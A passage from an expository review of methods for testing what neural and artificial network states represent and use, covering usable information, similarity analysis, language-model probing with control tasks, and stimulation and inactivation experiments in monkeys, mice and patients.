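In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define a quantity that can rise and fall in this way. Their opening example is an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. In practice, someone without the key learns almost nothing from it.

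They therefore measure information relative to a class of decoders, V. Given a response r, each decoder in the class assigns a probability to every possible value of the feature s. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, so a decoder that gives the truth a probability of one half incurs a penalty of one bit. H_V(s|r) is the lowest average penalty that the class can achieve, and H_V(s) is the lowest it can achieve without r. The usable information is the difference:

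I_V(r → s) = H_V(s) − H_V(s|r)

If V contains every possible decoder, the usable information equals the mutual information, and differences in format disappear. (Causal analyses of networks run into a related problem when they allow unrestricted maps.)

The two-unit state shows how much the class matters. Take the class of logistic decoders, which compute a weighted sum z of the units plus a constant, and then give "present" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z). Whatever the weights are,

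z(0,0) + z(1,1) = z(1,0) + z(0,1)

because both sides contain each weight once and the constant twice. The average value of z is therefore the same when the feature is present as when it is absent. The penalty grows ever more steeply as z moves in the wrong direction, so spreading the four values out around their average cannot help. The best logistic decoder sets z to zero every time and gives "present" a probability of one half. Its penalty is one bit, the same as without the units, so the usable information is zero.

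A linear decoder with a threshold can still get three of the four patterns right. If a logistic decoder does the same, with z = 1 for both "present" patterns and z = −1 when both units are 0, its equation gives z = 3 when both units are 1, which is the pattern it gets wrong. It assigns a probability of 73 per cent to the correct answer for three patterns and 95 per cent to the wrong answer for the fourth. Its average penalty is about 1.4 bits, compared with 1 bit if it ignored the units.

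A decoder that uses only which side of the threshold the sum falls on, and gives the right probability for each side, gains about 0.31 bits. Three patterns fall on one side, and two of those three go with "present". The fourth falls on the other side, where the answer is certain.

| Class of decoders | Usable information from two units | After adding the third unit |
|---|---|---|
| All possible decoders | 1 bit | 1 bit |
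| Weighted sum, then a threshold | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| Weighted sum, then a logistic function | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Processing makes existing information more usable but creates no new information, so it does not violate the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains this better than Xu and colleagues, who describe computation as creating usable information in violation of the inequality. The inequality applies to the quantity in the top row of the table, which does not change.

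The choice of decoder class needs a justification. DiCarlo and Cox defend linear decoders on the grounds that one neuron can add up weighted inputs and fire if the total passes a threshold. Baker and colleagues object that a linear decoder may be too weak, because single neurons can do more than sum and threshold their inputs. They add that it may also be too strong, because it can draw on every recorded cell, whereas a real neuron receives input from only a few of them.

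At the other extreme, the class of decoders could include the animal's own visual system, which recognises objects from the retina's output. By this standard, the retina already holds object identity in a usable format. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which arguably represents its original contents only for someone with the key. The comparison is fair, but a class this broad cannot explain why the later stages of vision exist.

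### Two meanings of transformation

The transformation criterion requires a state to result from processing and to have a form that later stages can use, but a state can meet one requirement without the other.

Suppose unit x is 1 when a predator is near and 0 otherwise, and unit a switches on and off at random. The next stage copies a but replaces x with a unit b, which is 1 when exactly one of a and x is 1. The predator is then near when exactly one of a and b is 1, so the new state is the two-unit state of the example. This is a simple cipher, with a as the key. The processing has kept all the information about the predator but put it in a format that leaves a logistic decoder with no usable information.

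In the opposite and more ordinary case, a linear decoder can read a feature from the raw input without any prior processing. For example, the overall brightness of a picture is the sum of the brightness of its pixels, so a linear decoder can read it perfectly from the pixels.

A decoder trained on one stage tests only the format of the information at that stage. To find out whether processing produced that format, a researcher has to apply the same class of decoders to an earlier stage and compare the results, as DiCarlo and Cox did with IT recordings and a simulated V1. Even then, the later stage might have received its information by another route. In an artificial network, the researcher can check this by looking at the connections, but in a brain, checking usually takes further experiments.

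### Comparing whole sets of responses

A decoder tests one feature at a time. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the responses of two systems to a whole set of stimuli, and it works even if one system is a monkey's brain and the other an artificial network with a different number of units. Pohl and colleagues describe the basic procedure:

1. Show each of N stimuli several times and average the responses to it.
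2. For each pair of stimuli, calculate how much the two average responses differ. The most common measure is 1 − ρ, where ρ is their correlation across cells.
3. Arrange the results in an N × N table, the dissimilarity matrix.
4. Do the same for the second system with the same stimuli, and measure how well the two matrices agree, often by comparing the rank order of their entries.

Comparing two systems by their dissimilarity matrices doesn't require matching cells in one to units in the other. If a brain area responds in roughly one way to faces and another to houses, its matrix will have blocks of low values within each category and high values between them. That suggests the area is sensitive to the distinction between faces and houses and fairly invariant to differences among faces. Because the first step averages out variation between repeated showings of the same stimulus, the matrix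 provides little evidence about specificity.

The two-unit and three-unit states show how looking only for blocks can go wrong. The table gives the squared straight-line distance between each pair of patterns before and after the third unit is added.

| Pair of patterns | Same answer? | Two units | Three units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off, both on | Yes, absent | 2 | 3 |
| Only the first on, only the second on | Yes, present | 2 | 2 |
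| Both off, only the first on | No | 1 | 1 |
| Both off, only the second on | No | 1 | 1 |
| Both on, only the first on | No | 1 | 2 |
| Both on, only the second on | No | 1 | 2 |

With three units, a linear decoder gets every case right. Yet patterns with the same answer are further apart on average (2.5) than patterns with different answers (1.5), so a researcher looking for blocks would find none. The rank correlation between the last two columns is about 0.67, which would make the states look fairly similar, even though a logistic decoder gets every case right from the three-unit state and performs at chance on the other.

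The matrix does contain the missing information. Baker and colleagues cite a proof that the distances between all pairs of stimuli are enough to predict how well a linear decoder could separate any two groups of them. In the example, the distances for two units fit a flat square, while those for three units require a three-dimensional shape. But a single score for how well two matrices agree averages over every distinction among the stimuli, and the distinction that matters to an animal may contribute little to that score.

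RSA can also detect differences that would not affect a linear decoder's accuracy. If one unit's activation becomes ten times as large, dividing that unit's weight by ten keeps the decoder's output the same. But the distances between activity patterns change a great deal, because that unit now dominates them.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this dependence explicit. They restrict the maps between two layers to a certain class, then measure how much of the variance in one layer's activations the best map from the other can explain. They do this in both directions and take the lower result, so that a layer does not count as similar to another merely because it contains everything the other does. The strictest class allows only rotations of the activations as a whole, the next also allows rescaling them all by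 the same factor, and the most permissive allows any linear map plus a constant.

They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained vision networks. In every pair, the layers were more alike under a more permissive class. In the simpler networks, scores from RSA and a related measure, centred kernel alignment, closely followed the results for the middle class, with R² values of 0.91 and 0.94 respectively (1 would be perfect agreement). RSA therefore behaves as if the systems could rotate and rescale a set of responses but not adjust the weight of a single unit.

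Almudévar and Ortega also used stitching, which passes activations from one network through a trained map and into the later layers of another. When two layers could reconstruct each other almost perfectly, the second network nearly always classified pictures about as well as before. But it often did so even when the layers were quite different, because its later layers needed only the information relevant to the task. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two systems perform a task differently. The experiments covered only vision networks, and none were transformers, the type most language models use.

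Stitching often worked in only one direction, since one layer may have lost information that the other still held. Layers that were equally good for sorting pictures into 100 categories were nearly always equally good for sorting them into 20 broader ones, but not the other way round.

### What a successful decoder establishes

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that decodability is a poor guide to what patterns of neural activity represent. They reject as false an inference that many brain-imaging studies rely on, which they call "the decoder's dictum": if researchers can decode information from these patterns, this is strong evidence about what the patterns represent.

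The main difficulty is that the experimenter chooses the decoder and the categories, and supplies the right answers during training. Cells further along in the brain may combine the same activity with quite different weights, or may not receive it at all, and some signals that are easy to decode have no detectable effect on behaviour. Hung and colleagues wrote that later areas could use a linear readout of IT, but that their results did not show that the brain uses the same scheme.

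A decoder can even succeed when it assumes the wrong format. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which a system encoded numbers in binary, but the decoder used features of their decimal form. The decoding worked because each decimal number corresponds to exactly one binary number. For single digits, a decoder with one feature per digit can use a weighted sum to match "5" with 101 and "6" with 110, without any binary arithmetic. Successful decoding therefore doesn't show that the system used decimal numbers.

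Pohl and colleagues distinguish two uses of decoders, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Researchers can use a decoder to estimate how much information a response carries. This estimate is a lower bound, because a better decoder might extract more, so they should use the most powerful decoder the data allow. Researchers can also use a decoder to model how the brain itself reads the response, in which case they should limit the decoder to what downstream cells could plausibly do.

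If a linear decoder fails to extract information from a neural population, that is some evidence that a single downstream neuron could not extract it either, but it does not show that the information is absent. Similarly, if a linear decoder reads colour from an area better than shape, the area may carry more information about colour, or it may carry as much about shape in a non-linear form.

### When the probe does the work

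Researchers who study language models worried about the opposite problem, that powerful probes succeed too easily. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned a label, so "walk" might be labelled an adverb wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

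Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies. A probe with low selectivity can learn almost any labelling of words, so we can infer little about the model from its success with real grammar.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One intermediate layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One intermediate layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

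The probe with 1,000 intermediate units gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task and more than 21 on the meaningless one. Linear probes labelled parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, and that this helps them memorise.

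Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between a model encoding grammar and a probe learning the task. They argued that if probing means estimating mutual information, the two are the same, and the best probe is always the most accurate one. But they also recognized that, by the data processing inequality, the internal states of BERT, another early language model, cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. They concluded that researchers needed a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

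Most of the disagreement disappears if we measure usable information, which is the information that a given class of decoders can extract. Pimentel and colleagues were right that a language model adds no information to the text if any decoder is allowed. Hewitt and Liang were asking about a limited class of decoders, and a model can add a great deal of information that those decoders can use.

The control task also has a weakness, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) exposed. The paper's probing method scored 74 per cent on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, so it looked worse than other probes when judged by selectivity. Yet other tests in the paper suggested that the method itself learned less than those probes did. The paper questions the assumption that a model's states cannot help with randomly assigned labels. If a state makes it easy to tell which word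 is present, it also makes any fixed list of labels for words easier to learn. Low selectivity may therefore be due to the state rather than the probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed scoring probes by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the model's states, instead of by accuracy. This measure reflects the effort of learning as well as the final result, and the paper found it more stable than accuracy across ten probe designs. Researchers still use control tasks with random labels, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied them to parts of speech.

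The choice of feature can matter as much as the choice of probe. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's states with a control that held only the identity of each word. For parts of speech, BERT's states gave a higher estimate of the information than the control in only five of eleven languages, probably because most words nearly always belong to the same part of speech. A probe that labels nouns and verbs with 97 per cent accuracy may therefore show little more than that the state identifies the word. For grammatical relations, such as whether "love" is the subject or the object of a sentence, BERT's states gave a higher estimate in every language they analysed, but by at most 12 per cent.

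### Disentangled formats

In one common sense, a state is disentangled if it keeps separate features on separate units or along separate dimensions. Area MT kept the direction of the dots and the reward on offer separate in this way, but prefrontal cortex did not. Baker and colleagues warn that researchers use the word for several different properties. They also cite work by Montero and others which found that greater disentanglement does not necessarily help a system handle new combinations of familiar features, such as a red square after it has seen only red circles and blue squares. Many researchers have expected it to help.

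For example, suppose one unit is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and another is 1 for a square and 0 for a circle, so the state is fully disentangled. A linear decoder is trained to detect squares using only a blue circle, a red circle and a blue square. It could use the shape unit alone, or it could subtract the colour unit from the shape unit and answer "square" if the result is above one half. Both rules fit all three examples, but only the first recognises a red square. The format makes the right rule available to later stages, but whether they learn it depends on how they are trained.

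## Stimulation, inactivation and lesions that test what the brain uses

A decoder can show that cells hold information in a form that later stages could use. To test whether later stages do use it, researchers change the cells' activity while keeping the input the same. If the animal's behaviour then changes in the way one would predict from the cells' responses, that is good evidence of causal efficacy. Some of the clearest such experiments use the moving dots.

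### Adding a signal to MT

MT suits such experiments because neighbouring cells prefer similar directions of motion, so a weak current from a fine electrode excites mostly cells with the same preference. Salzman, Britten and Newsome used this property in experiments on three monkeys. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the work in detail. At each site, they found the cells' preferred direction and put the dots in the part of the monkey's view that those cells responded to. The dots moved in either the preferred direction or the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, they applied a 10-microamp current for as long as the dots were visible.

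The current made the monkeys report the preferred direction more often. In one experiment, it changed their answers by as much as if an extra 7.7 per cent of the dots had moved in that direction. In another, the equivalent was 20.1 per cent. The effect was statistically significant at 30 of the 62 sites, and at 29 of those 30 it favoured the preferred direction. If the current had been equally likely to push the answers either way, the probability of at least 29 of the 30 favouring the preferred direction would have been about one in 35 million.

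Several checks suggest that the current affected the monkey's judgement of the dots rather than the eye movement with which it answered. The preferred direction and the position of the targets varied widely between sites. In one case, stimulating two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart biased the answers in opposite directions, because the cells there had opposite preferences. The effect shrank or vanished when the dots were outside the part of the view that the stimulated cells covered.

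The monkeys also had no incentive to go along with the current deliberately, because they received juice only for correct answers about the dots and the current reduced their rewards. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) points out that on trials without current the monkeys leaned slightly towards the direction opposite to the one the current favoured, apparently to keep their two answers about equally frequent. A monkey that could tell when the current was on would have done better to make this correction only on those trials.

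Damage to MT impairs monkeys' judgments of motion, as expected if they rely on that area. Newsome and colleagues report that the day after a small injection of a neurotoxin, a monkey needed three to eight times as many coherently moving dots to judge their direction. It judged motion on the other side of its visual field as well as before, and could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes on the affected side.

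A task with two possible answers cannot show whether the current adds something like motion to what the monkey sees or only biases it towards one answer. Nichols and Newsome (2002), in *Middle temporal visual area microstimulation influences veridical judgments of motion direction*, therefore let monkeys report any direction. The current changed their reports even when the visual motion was as strong as possible. It also changed them when the monkeys answered with a hand movement instead of an eye movement.

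The reports also helped to show how later stages combine signals from MT. One possibility is vector averaging, in which the estimated direction is that of the sum

Σ rᵢ uᵢ

where uᵢ is an arrow of length one in cell i's preferred direction and rᵢ is the cell's response. Suppose the dots move upwards, and the current excites cells that prefer rightward motion a third as strongly as the dots excite the upward ones. The sum is three units up and one to the right, so the monkey should report a direction about 18 degrees to the right of vertical. On the alternative, "winner takes all", only the strongest signal counts and the monkey should report exactly upwards. Nichols and Newsome found evidence of averaging even when the two directions were far apart. When they were nearly opposite (more than about 135 degrees apart, according to Cicmil and Krug), the signals seemed to compete, as the second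 rule predicts.

Unlike monkeys, people can describe what electrical stimulation makes them see. Rauschecker, Dastjerdi and colleagues (2011), in *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex*, studied three patients with electrodes in their brains. Stimulating the human counterpart of MT reliably gave them an illusion of motion.

### Activity that predicts a choice

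Interventions are difficult, and rarely possible in people, so researchers also look in ordinary recordings for signs that the brain uses a cell's activity. When a monkey sees the same dots many times, its answers vary, and so does the cell's firing. *Choice probability* measures how closely these two kinds of variation match. For two trials with identical dots but different answers, it is the chance that the cell fired more on the trial when the monkey chose the answer the cell favours. It is 0.5 if firing and choice are unrelated, and 1 if the cell always fires more when the monkey chooses that answer.

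The 1996 paper *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* established choice probability as a measure for MT cells. A value above 0.5 does not by itself show that the cell influences the choice. The cell might only share its fluctuations with other cells that do, or it might receive a signal from areas where the decision has already taken shape. Pohl and colleagues mention areas that monitor the animal's own behaviour, whose activity would follow the choice without contributing to it. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* separated the contributions of stimulus and choice to single cells' firing in two areas, and warns that choice probabilities can misrepresent both contributions.

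A 2026 study, *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, measured choice probability in four monkeys before and after silencing the cells at the recording site. Two of the monkeys judged motion and two judged shapes. The choice signals were measured in the local field potential, a voltage that reflects the activity of many cells near an electrode. If local firing produces such a signal, silencing the cells should remove it, and any signal that remains must come from elsewhere. The study traces the signals to distinct sources, which appear in different frequency bands of the voltage.

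Choice probability also does not measure whether a cell's activity carries correct information about the stimulus. In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri and colleagues (2017) proposed looking for *intersection information*, the part of a neural response's information about the stimulus that also informs the choice. If an animal uses this information, it should choose correctly more often on trials when the neural response indicates the correct stimulus.

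For example, suppose the dots move left or right equally often. Two cells each indicate the correct direction on 80 per cent of trials, with independent errors, and the monkey's answer always follows the first cell. Each cell then carries 0.28 bits about the dots. The second cell also carries about 0.1 bits about the answer, because both usually match the dots. But the monkey is right 80 per cent of the time whether the second cell is right or wrong, whereas it is right exactly when the first cell is right. The comparison therefore picks out the first cell. It would fail if the second cell copied the first, because the copy would pass the test without affecting the answer.

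Grootswagers and colleagues applied a similar idea to human brain scans in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (2018). They trained linear decoders to distinguish object categories using the activity in small patches of the brain. If the brain reads this activity in roughly the same way, people should categorise an object faster when its activity lies further from the decoder's boundary between categories. The researchers could decode category throughout the visual parts of the brain, but only some patches predicted how people categorised the objects, and the best predictors were towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex.

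A patch that fails this test may still contribute to behaviour if the brain uses its activity differently from the decoder. It may also pass only because its activity mirrors that of another patch that contributes to the behaviour. The method is most useful for narrowing down where to intervene.

### Silencing MT and LIP

LIP looks more important than MT when judged by choice-related activity. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, found an average choice probability of 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. The firing of LIP cells also rises or falls gradually during a decision, as a running total of the evidence should, and many researchers had taken LIP to be a place where the brain adds up the evidence.

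Katz and colleagues then silenced each area in the same two monkeys with muscimol. Electrodes a millimetre from the injection confirmed that the cells had stopped firing. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion fell by 68.5 per cent. It recovered when the experimenters moved the motion to a part of the visual field that the injection had not affected, so the monkeys had not become drowsy or lost interest. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by only 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and the monkeys showed no new preference for either answer.

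A negative result like this is weak evidence unless the drug had some effect. Katz and colleagues therefore gave the monkeys a second task in every session, in which two targets flashed up and the monkey could look at either. With LIP silenced, the monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often, by about 9 per cent on average, and their eye movements to that side landed less accurately. Silencing LIP evidently affected behaviour, but judging motion did not seem to depend on LIP.

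LIP's activity therefore predicts the choice better than the other area's does, even though LIP made much less difference to the choice. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's decision signals might be feedback from elsewhere or a by-product of long training. They leave open the possibility that LIP contributes to the decision alongside other areas, any of which could support it without LIP.

### LIP and the speed of decisions

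Ten years earlier, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, had found that LIP does affect decisions. They stimulated 24 sites in two monkeys that could answer as soon as they were ready. One of the two targets lay where the stimulated cells responded. The current made the monkeys choose this target slightly more often, as if an extra 2.1 per cent of the dots had moved towards it for one monkey and an extra 1.0 per cent for the other.

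The effect on timing was larger, at least in the first monkey. The current sped up choices of the favoured target as much as an extra 4.3 per cent of the dots would have, and slowed choices of the other target as much as an extra 7.7 per cent would have. The current did not change how quickly the monkeys made the same eye movements when they had no decision to make.

Hanks and colleagues explain this with a model in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two limits:

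V(t) = V₀ + kCt + noise

V is the running total, C is the coherence of the dots (negative for motion towards the other target), k is a constant, and V₀ is the starting point. The monkey chooses one target if V reaches an upper limit and the other if it reaches a lower one. The effects of stimulating MT fit a change in C equivalent to 9.3 per cent of the dots, with no change in V₀. The effects of stimulating LIP fit a shift in V₀ of 16.9 per cent of the distance towards the limit, with no clear change in C.

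A head start affects speed more than choice. If there is no coherent motion and the limits would otherwise be equally far away, a head start towards one limit raises the chance that V reaches it first from 50 to about 58 per cent. When the motion is strong, V will still nearly always reach the correct limit, but it has about 17 per cent less far to go if the head start is towards that limit and about 17 per cent further if it is towards the other.

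| | MT | LIP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 | Katz and colleagues |
| Effect of stimulation on choice, at sites with similar effects on timing | 11.1% of dots | 1.6% of dots | Hanks and colleagues |
| Loss of sensitivity after silencing | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) | Katz and colleagues |

These results conflict less than they appear to. A signal added to LIP can affect later stages of processing even if those stages could function without LIP. Stimulation had a small effect on choice. Katz and colleagues fixed how long the monkeys watched, so their experiment could not have detected a change in decision time. They also note that current in LIP can excite connected areas, so some of the effect of stimulation may not be due to LIP.

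### When the rest of the brain compensates

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that earlier experiments had silenced too little of LIP and averaged over too many trials. They mapped the relevant cells in four monkeys and found them spread over 6 to 10 millimetres from front to back. Katz and colleagues had silenced a region about 5 millimetres across. Jeurissen and colleagues silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, on one side of the brain, and analysed the first hundred trials separately.

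All four monkeys at first chose the target on the affected side less often. Two judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. The bias gradually faded and was almost gone by the 500th trial, although the cells remained silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. The fourth monkey instead received a drug that acts only on cells carrying an added receptor, and its bias grew with the dose.

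At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still strongly preferred a treat on the unaffected side, so the recovery was not general. Other parts of the brain seem to have taken over LIP's role in this task, though the experiment does not show which.

This accounts for much but not quite all of the disagreement about LIP. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of compensation within and across sessions and found none. They also put both targets on the affected side, to prevent the other hemisphere from compensating, and still found no clear effect. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that in a smaller inactivation, cells at the edge of the silenced region might take over too quickly for anyone to notice, which is plausible but untested.

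LIP seems to contribute something, but what it contributes is less clear. Silencing it in one hemisphere mainly biased choices against one side, without consistently reducing sensitivity to the motion. A monkey that expected less juice on that side would behave similarly. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the other hemisphere still had the evidence for both answers, so they would not expect silencing one hemisphere to reduce sensitivity much.

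MT shows compensation too. After the small lesions that Newsome and colleagues describe, the monkey recovered fully within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, recovered only partly. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, found much faster changes. They used a virus to give MT cells a light-sensitive protein, so that a weak red light could suppress firing in a cluster less than a millimetre across. The two monkeys could sometimes choose a small but certain reward, which they tended to take when unsure.

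When the light cut the cluster's firing by more than about 45 per cent, the monkeys chose its preferred direction less often, a shift equivalent to 2.1 per cent of the dots. Their confidence shifted in the same direction. The effect weakened over tens of minutes, as it had for LIP. It was also largely absent on trials when the dots and light lasted more than 350 milliseconds, so an experimenter who used only long trials might have concluded that the cluster played no part in the task.

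Silencing an area can still reveal a distinctive role. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023), silencing the superior colliculus, a midbrain area involved in eye movements, made monkeys take longer to decide, especially when the motion was weak, as if they needed more evidence before stopping. For the weakest motion, the delay was about five times that in a simple eye movement. Silencing LIP does not produce this pattern, even though the two areas are connected in both directions.

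### Making a mouse act as if it were somewhere else

Place cells are harder to stimulate selectively than MT cells because cells that prefer the same place are not clustered, so an electrode would excite cells for many places at once. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, instead used light to record from hundreds of cells and excite chosen ones. Mice with their heads held still ran along a two-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, they had to stop in a reward zone, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial.

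Robinson and colleagues identified cells that fired when mice were in the reward zone or near the start of a track. They excited one group or the other when the mice were in the middle of the track. On average, about 14 of the targeted cells responded in a session, and only about one from the other group. When the researchers excited the reward-zone cells, the mice licked early and then licked less in the real reward zone. Early licking increased more when more of these cells responded.

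Exciting the start-zone cells made the mice run past the reward zone more often, as they might if they took themselves to be further back than they were, and did not increase licking. Early licking alone could mean that the cells whose stimulation produced it trigger licking or signal reward, but neither idea explains why exciting the start-zone cells makes a mouse overshoot. As a control, Robinson and colleagues excited a larger number of cells that were not place cells, and the licking did not change, so extra activity in the hippocampus is not enough to change it.

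The light probably also excited some cells above or below the imaged layer. But the chosen cells responded more weakly to the light, on average, than they do naturally, which makes it less likely that the mice were reacting to an abnormally strong disturbance.

### Faces

In people, the evidence comes from patients who need surgery or have brain damage. Schalk and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, stimulated the fusiform face area of one patient while he looked at various objects. He reported seeing an illusory face whatever the object was. Stimulating nearby sites that responded to colour made him see rainbows. He did not report that the objects themselves changed.

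That last detail matters because researchers can decode information about objects other than faces from the fusiform face area. If the brain used this information to see those objects, one might expect the current to distort them. The result suggests that the brain does not use it, although only one patient was tested and the current may have been too crude to disturb a subtle pattern. The illusory faces, like other hallucinations, count as errors under the criterion of causal efficacy.

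Stimulation has affected other patients differently. Cicmil and Krug describe one study in which stimulation at two-thirds of face-selective sites caused face-related hallucinations or interfered with naming familiar faces. In another, stimulation over the fusiform face area produced either nothing or a simple flash of light. Electrodes on the surface of the brain affect a large and uncertain volume of tissue, and patients may differ in how their visual areas are arranged.

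The evidence from monkeys is more consistent. In an experiment by Afraz and colleagues that Cicmil and Krug review, monkeys judged whether pictures showed faces. Stimulating face-selective sites in the inferior temporal cortex made them answer "face" more often, and the effect was larger where the cells were more selective.

Lesions test whether people need the fusiform face area to perceive faces. Barton and colleagues (2002), in *Lesions of the fusiform face area impair perception of facial configuration in prosopagnosia*, tested people who had lost the ability to recognise faces. Those whose damage included the fusiform face area were poor at noticing changes in the spacing of a face's features. This links the area to perceiving that spacing, but strokes and injuries also damage tissue outside the area and can cut fibres that merely pass through it. Muscimol spares these fibres because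 it acts on cell bodies.

### Unnatural activity and unused information

Electrical stimulation makes nearby cells fire together in a rhythm the experimenter chose, unlike their response to a picture or to moving dots. It can also send signals backwards along fibres to the cells that provide input to the area, and leave some cells less active than before. Cicmil and Krug report that raising the current in MT from 10 to 80 microamps abolished the bias towards the stimulated cells' preferred direction and made the monkeys worse at the task overall. Using only the higher current, a researcher would have learned that MT matters for judging motion, but not that activity in a particular cluster favours a particular answer.

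Light allows finer control but also has side effects. In the experiment by Fetsch and colleagues, a few cells fired *more* under the light, probably because the light suppressed cells that normally inhibit them. Cells also fired in a burst when the light went off suddenly, so in most sessions the experimenters dimmed it gradually.

An effect that follows the cells' preferences is hard to explain by general disruption. The bias towards a preferred direction in MT and the opposite errors of Robinson and colleagues' mice are therefore stronger evidence than a drop in performance would be, though they don't settle exactly what the cells represent.

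When stimulation changes judgements in one task but not in another, the negative result is also informative, because the first task shows that the current was strong enough to have an effect. Cicmil and Krug describe two cases. Stimulating MT cells that respond to depth biased monkeys' judgements of large differences in depth but not of small ones, although some of the cells were sensitive enough to support both. Cells in the dorsal part of the medial superior temporal area, next to MT, respond both to the visual scene moving past and to signals from the sense of balance. Stimulating these cells changed monkeys' judgements of their heading when the cue was visual, but not when it came from the sense of balance.

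In both cases, cells carried information that would have helped with a task, but the monkeys apparently did not use the information from those cells. The cells' tuning for balance was weak. Most MT cells encode depth relative to the point where the eyes are looking, whereas the fine task required comparing two neighbouring surfaces. The information may therefore have been too weak to be useful, or in the wrong form for the task.

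Even then, the monkeys might use the same activity for something the experiment did not measure. Baker and colleagues count a state as used if it affects later behaviour through memory. An intervention that doesn't change a monkey's answer on a trial could still change what the monkey learns from that trial.

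## Interventions that test what artificial networks use

An artificial network with frozen weights doesn't learn from an intervention or adapt to it, as a monkey's brain can when an experimenter silences some of its cells. A researcher can also read every activation in the network, change any of them by an exact amount, and run the same input with and without the change. Changing one activation affects only that activation and whatever the network later computes from it, whereas electrical current applied to a brain spreads along nerve fibres.

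Artificial networks are well suited to testing causal efficacy, but the researcher still has to decide which activations to change. A feature such as "noun" usually corresponds to a direction across hundreds of units, not to a single unit. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to catalogue a great deal of information in networks' activations (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Many interventions start from such a probe and test whether the network uses the information it found.

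### Ablation and amnesic probing

Ablation means removing something from an internal state and letting the rest of the network run. The simplest kind sets a unit's activation to zero. To remove a direction w, written as a list of numbers with length one, from a state h, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h ← h − (h·w) w

For example, if h is (2, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then h·w is 2 and the ablated state is (0.8, −0.6). After the ablation, a probe that uses only w gets zero for every input.

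Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this into a test of whether a network uses what a probe can decode:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as each word's part of speech, from the network's states.
2. Remove the directions the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label.
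4. Run the rest of the network on the altered states and measure how well it does its usual task.

Removing many directions could hurt performance regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the network back the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its last step. If performance recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

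They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, which predicted words with about 94 per cent accuracy before any removal.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards (%) | Same number of random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
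| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Kind of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59 per cent of the time, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much harm removing the property did. Part of speech clearly mattered, because removing it did much more damage than removing random directions.

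The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states, which left very little information of any kind, and the random removal was almost as destructive. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 74 per cent, which suggests that the procedure had also removed other useful information.

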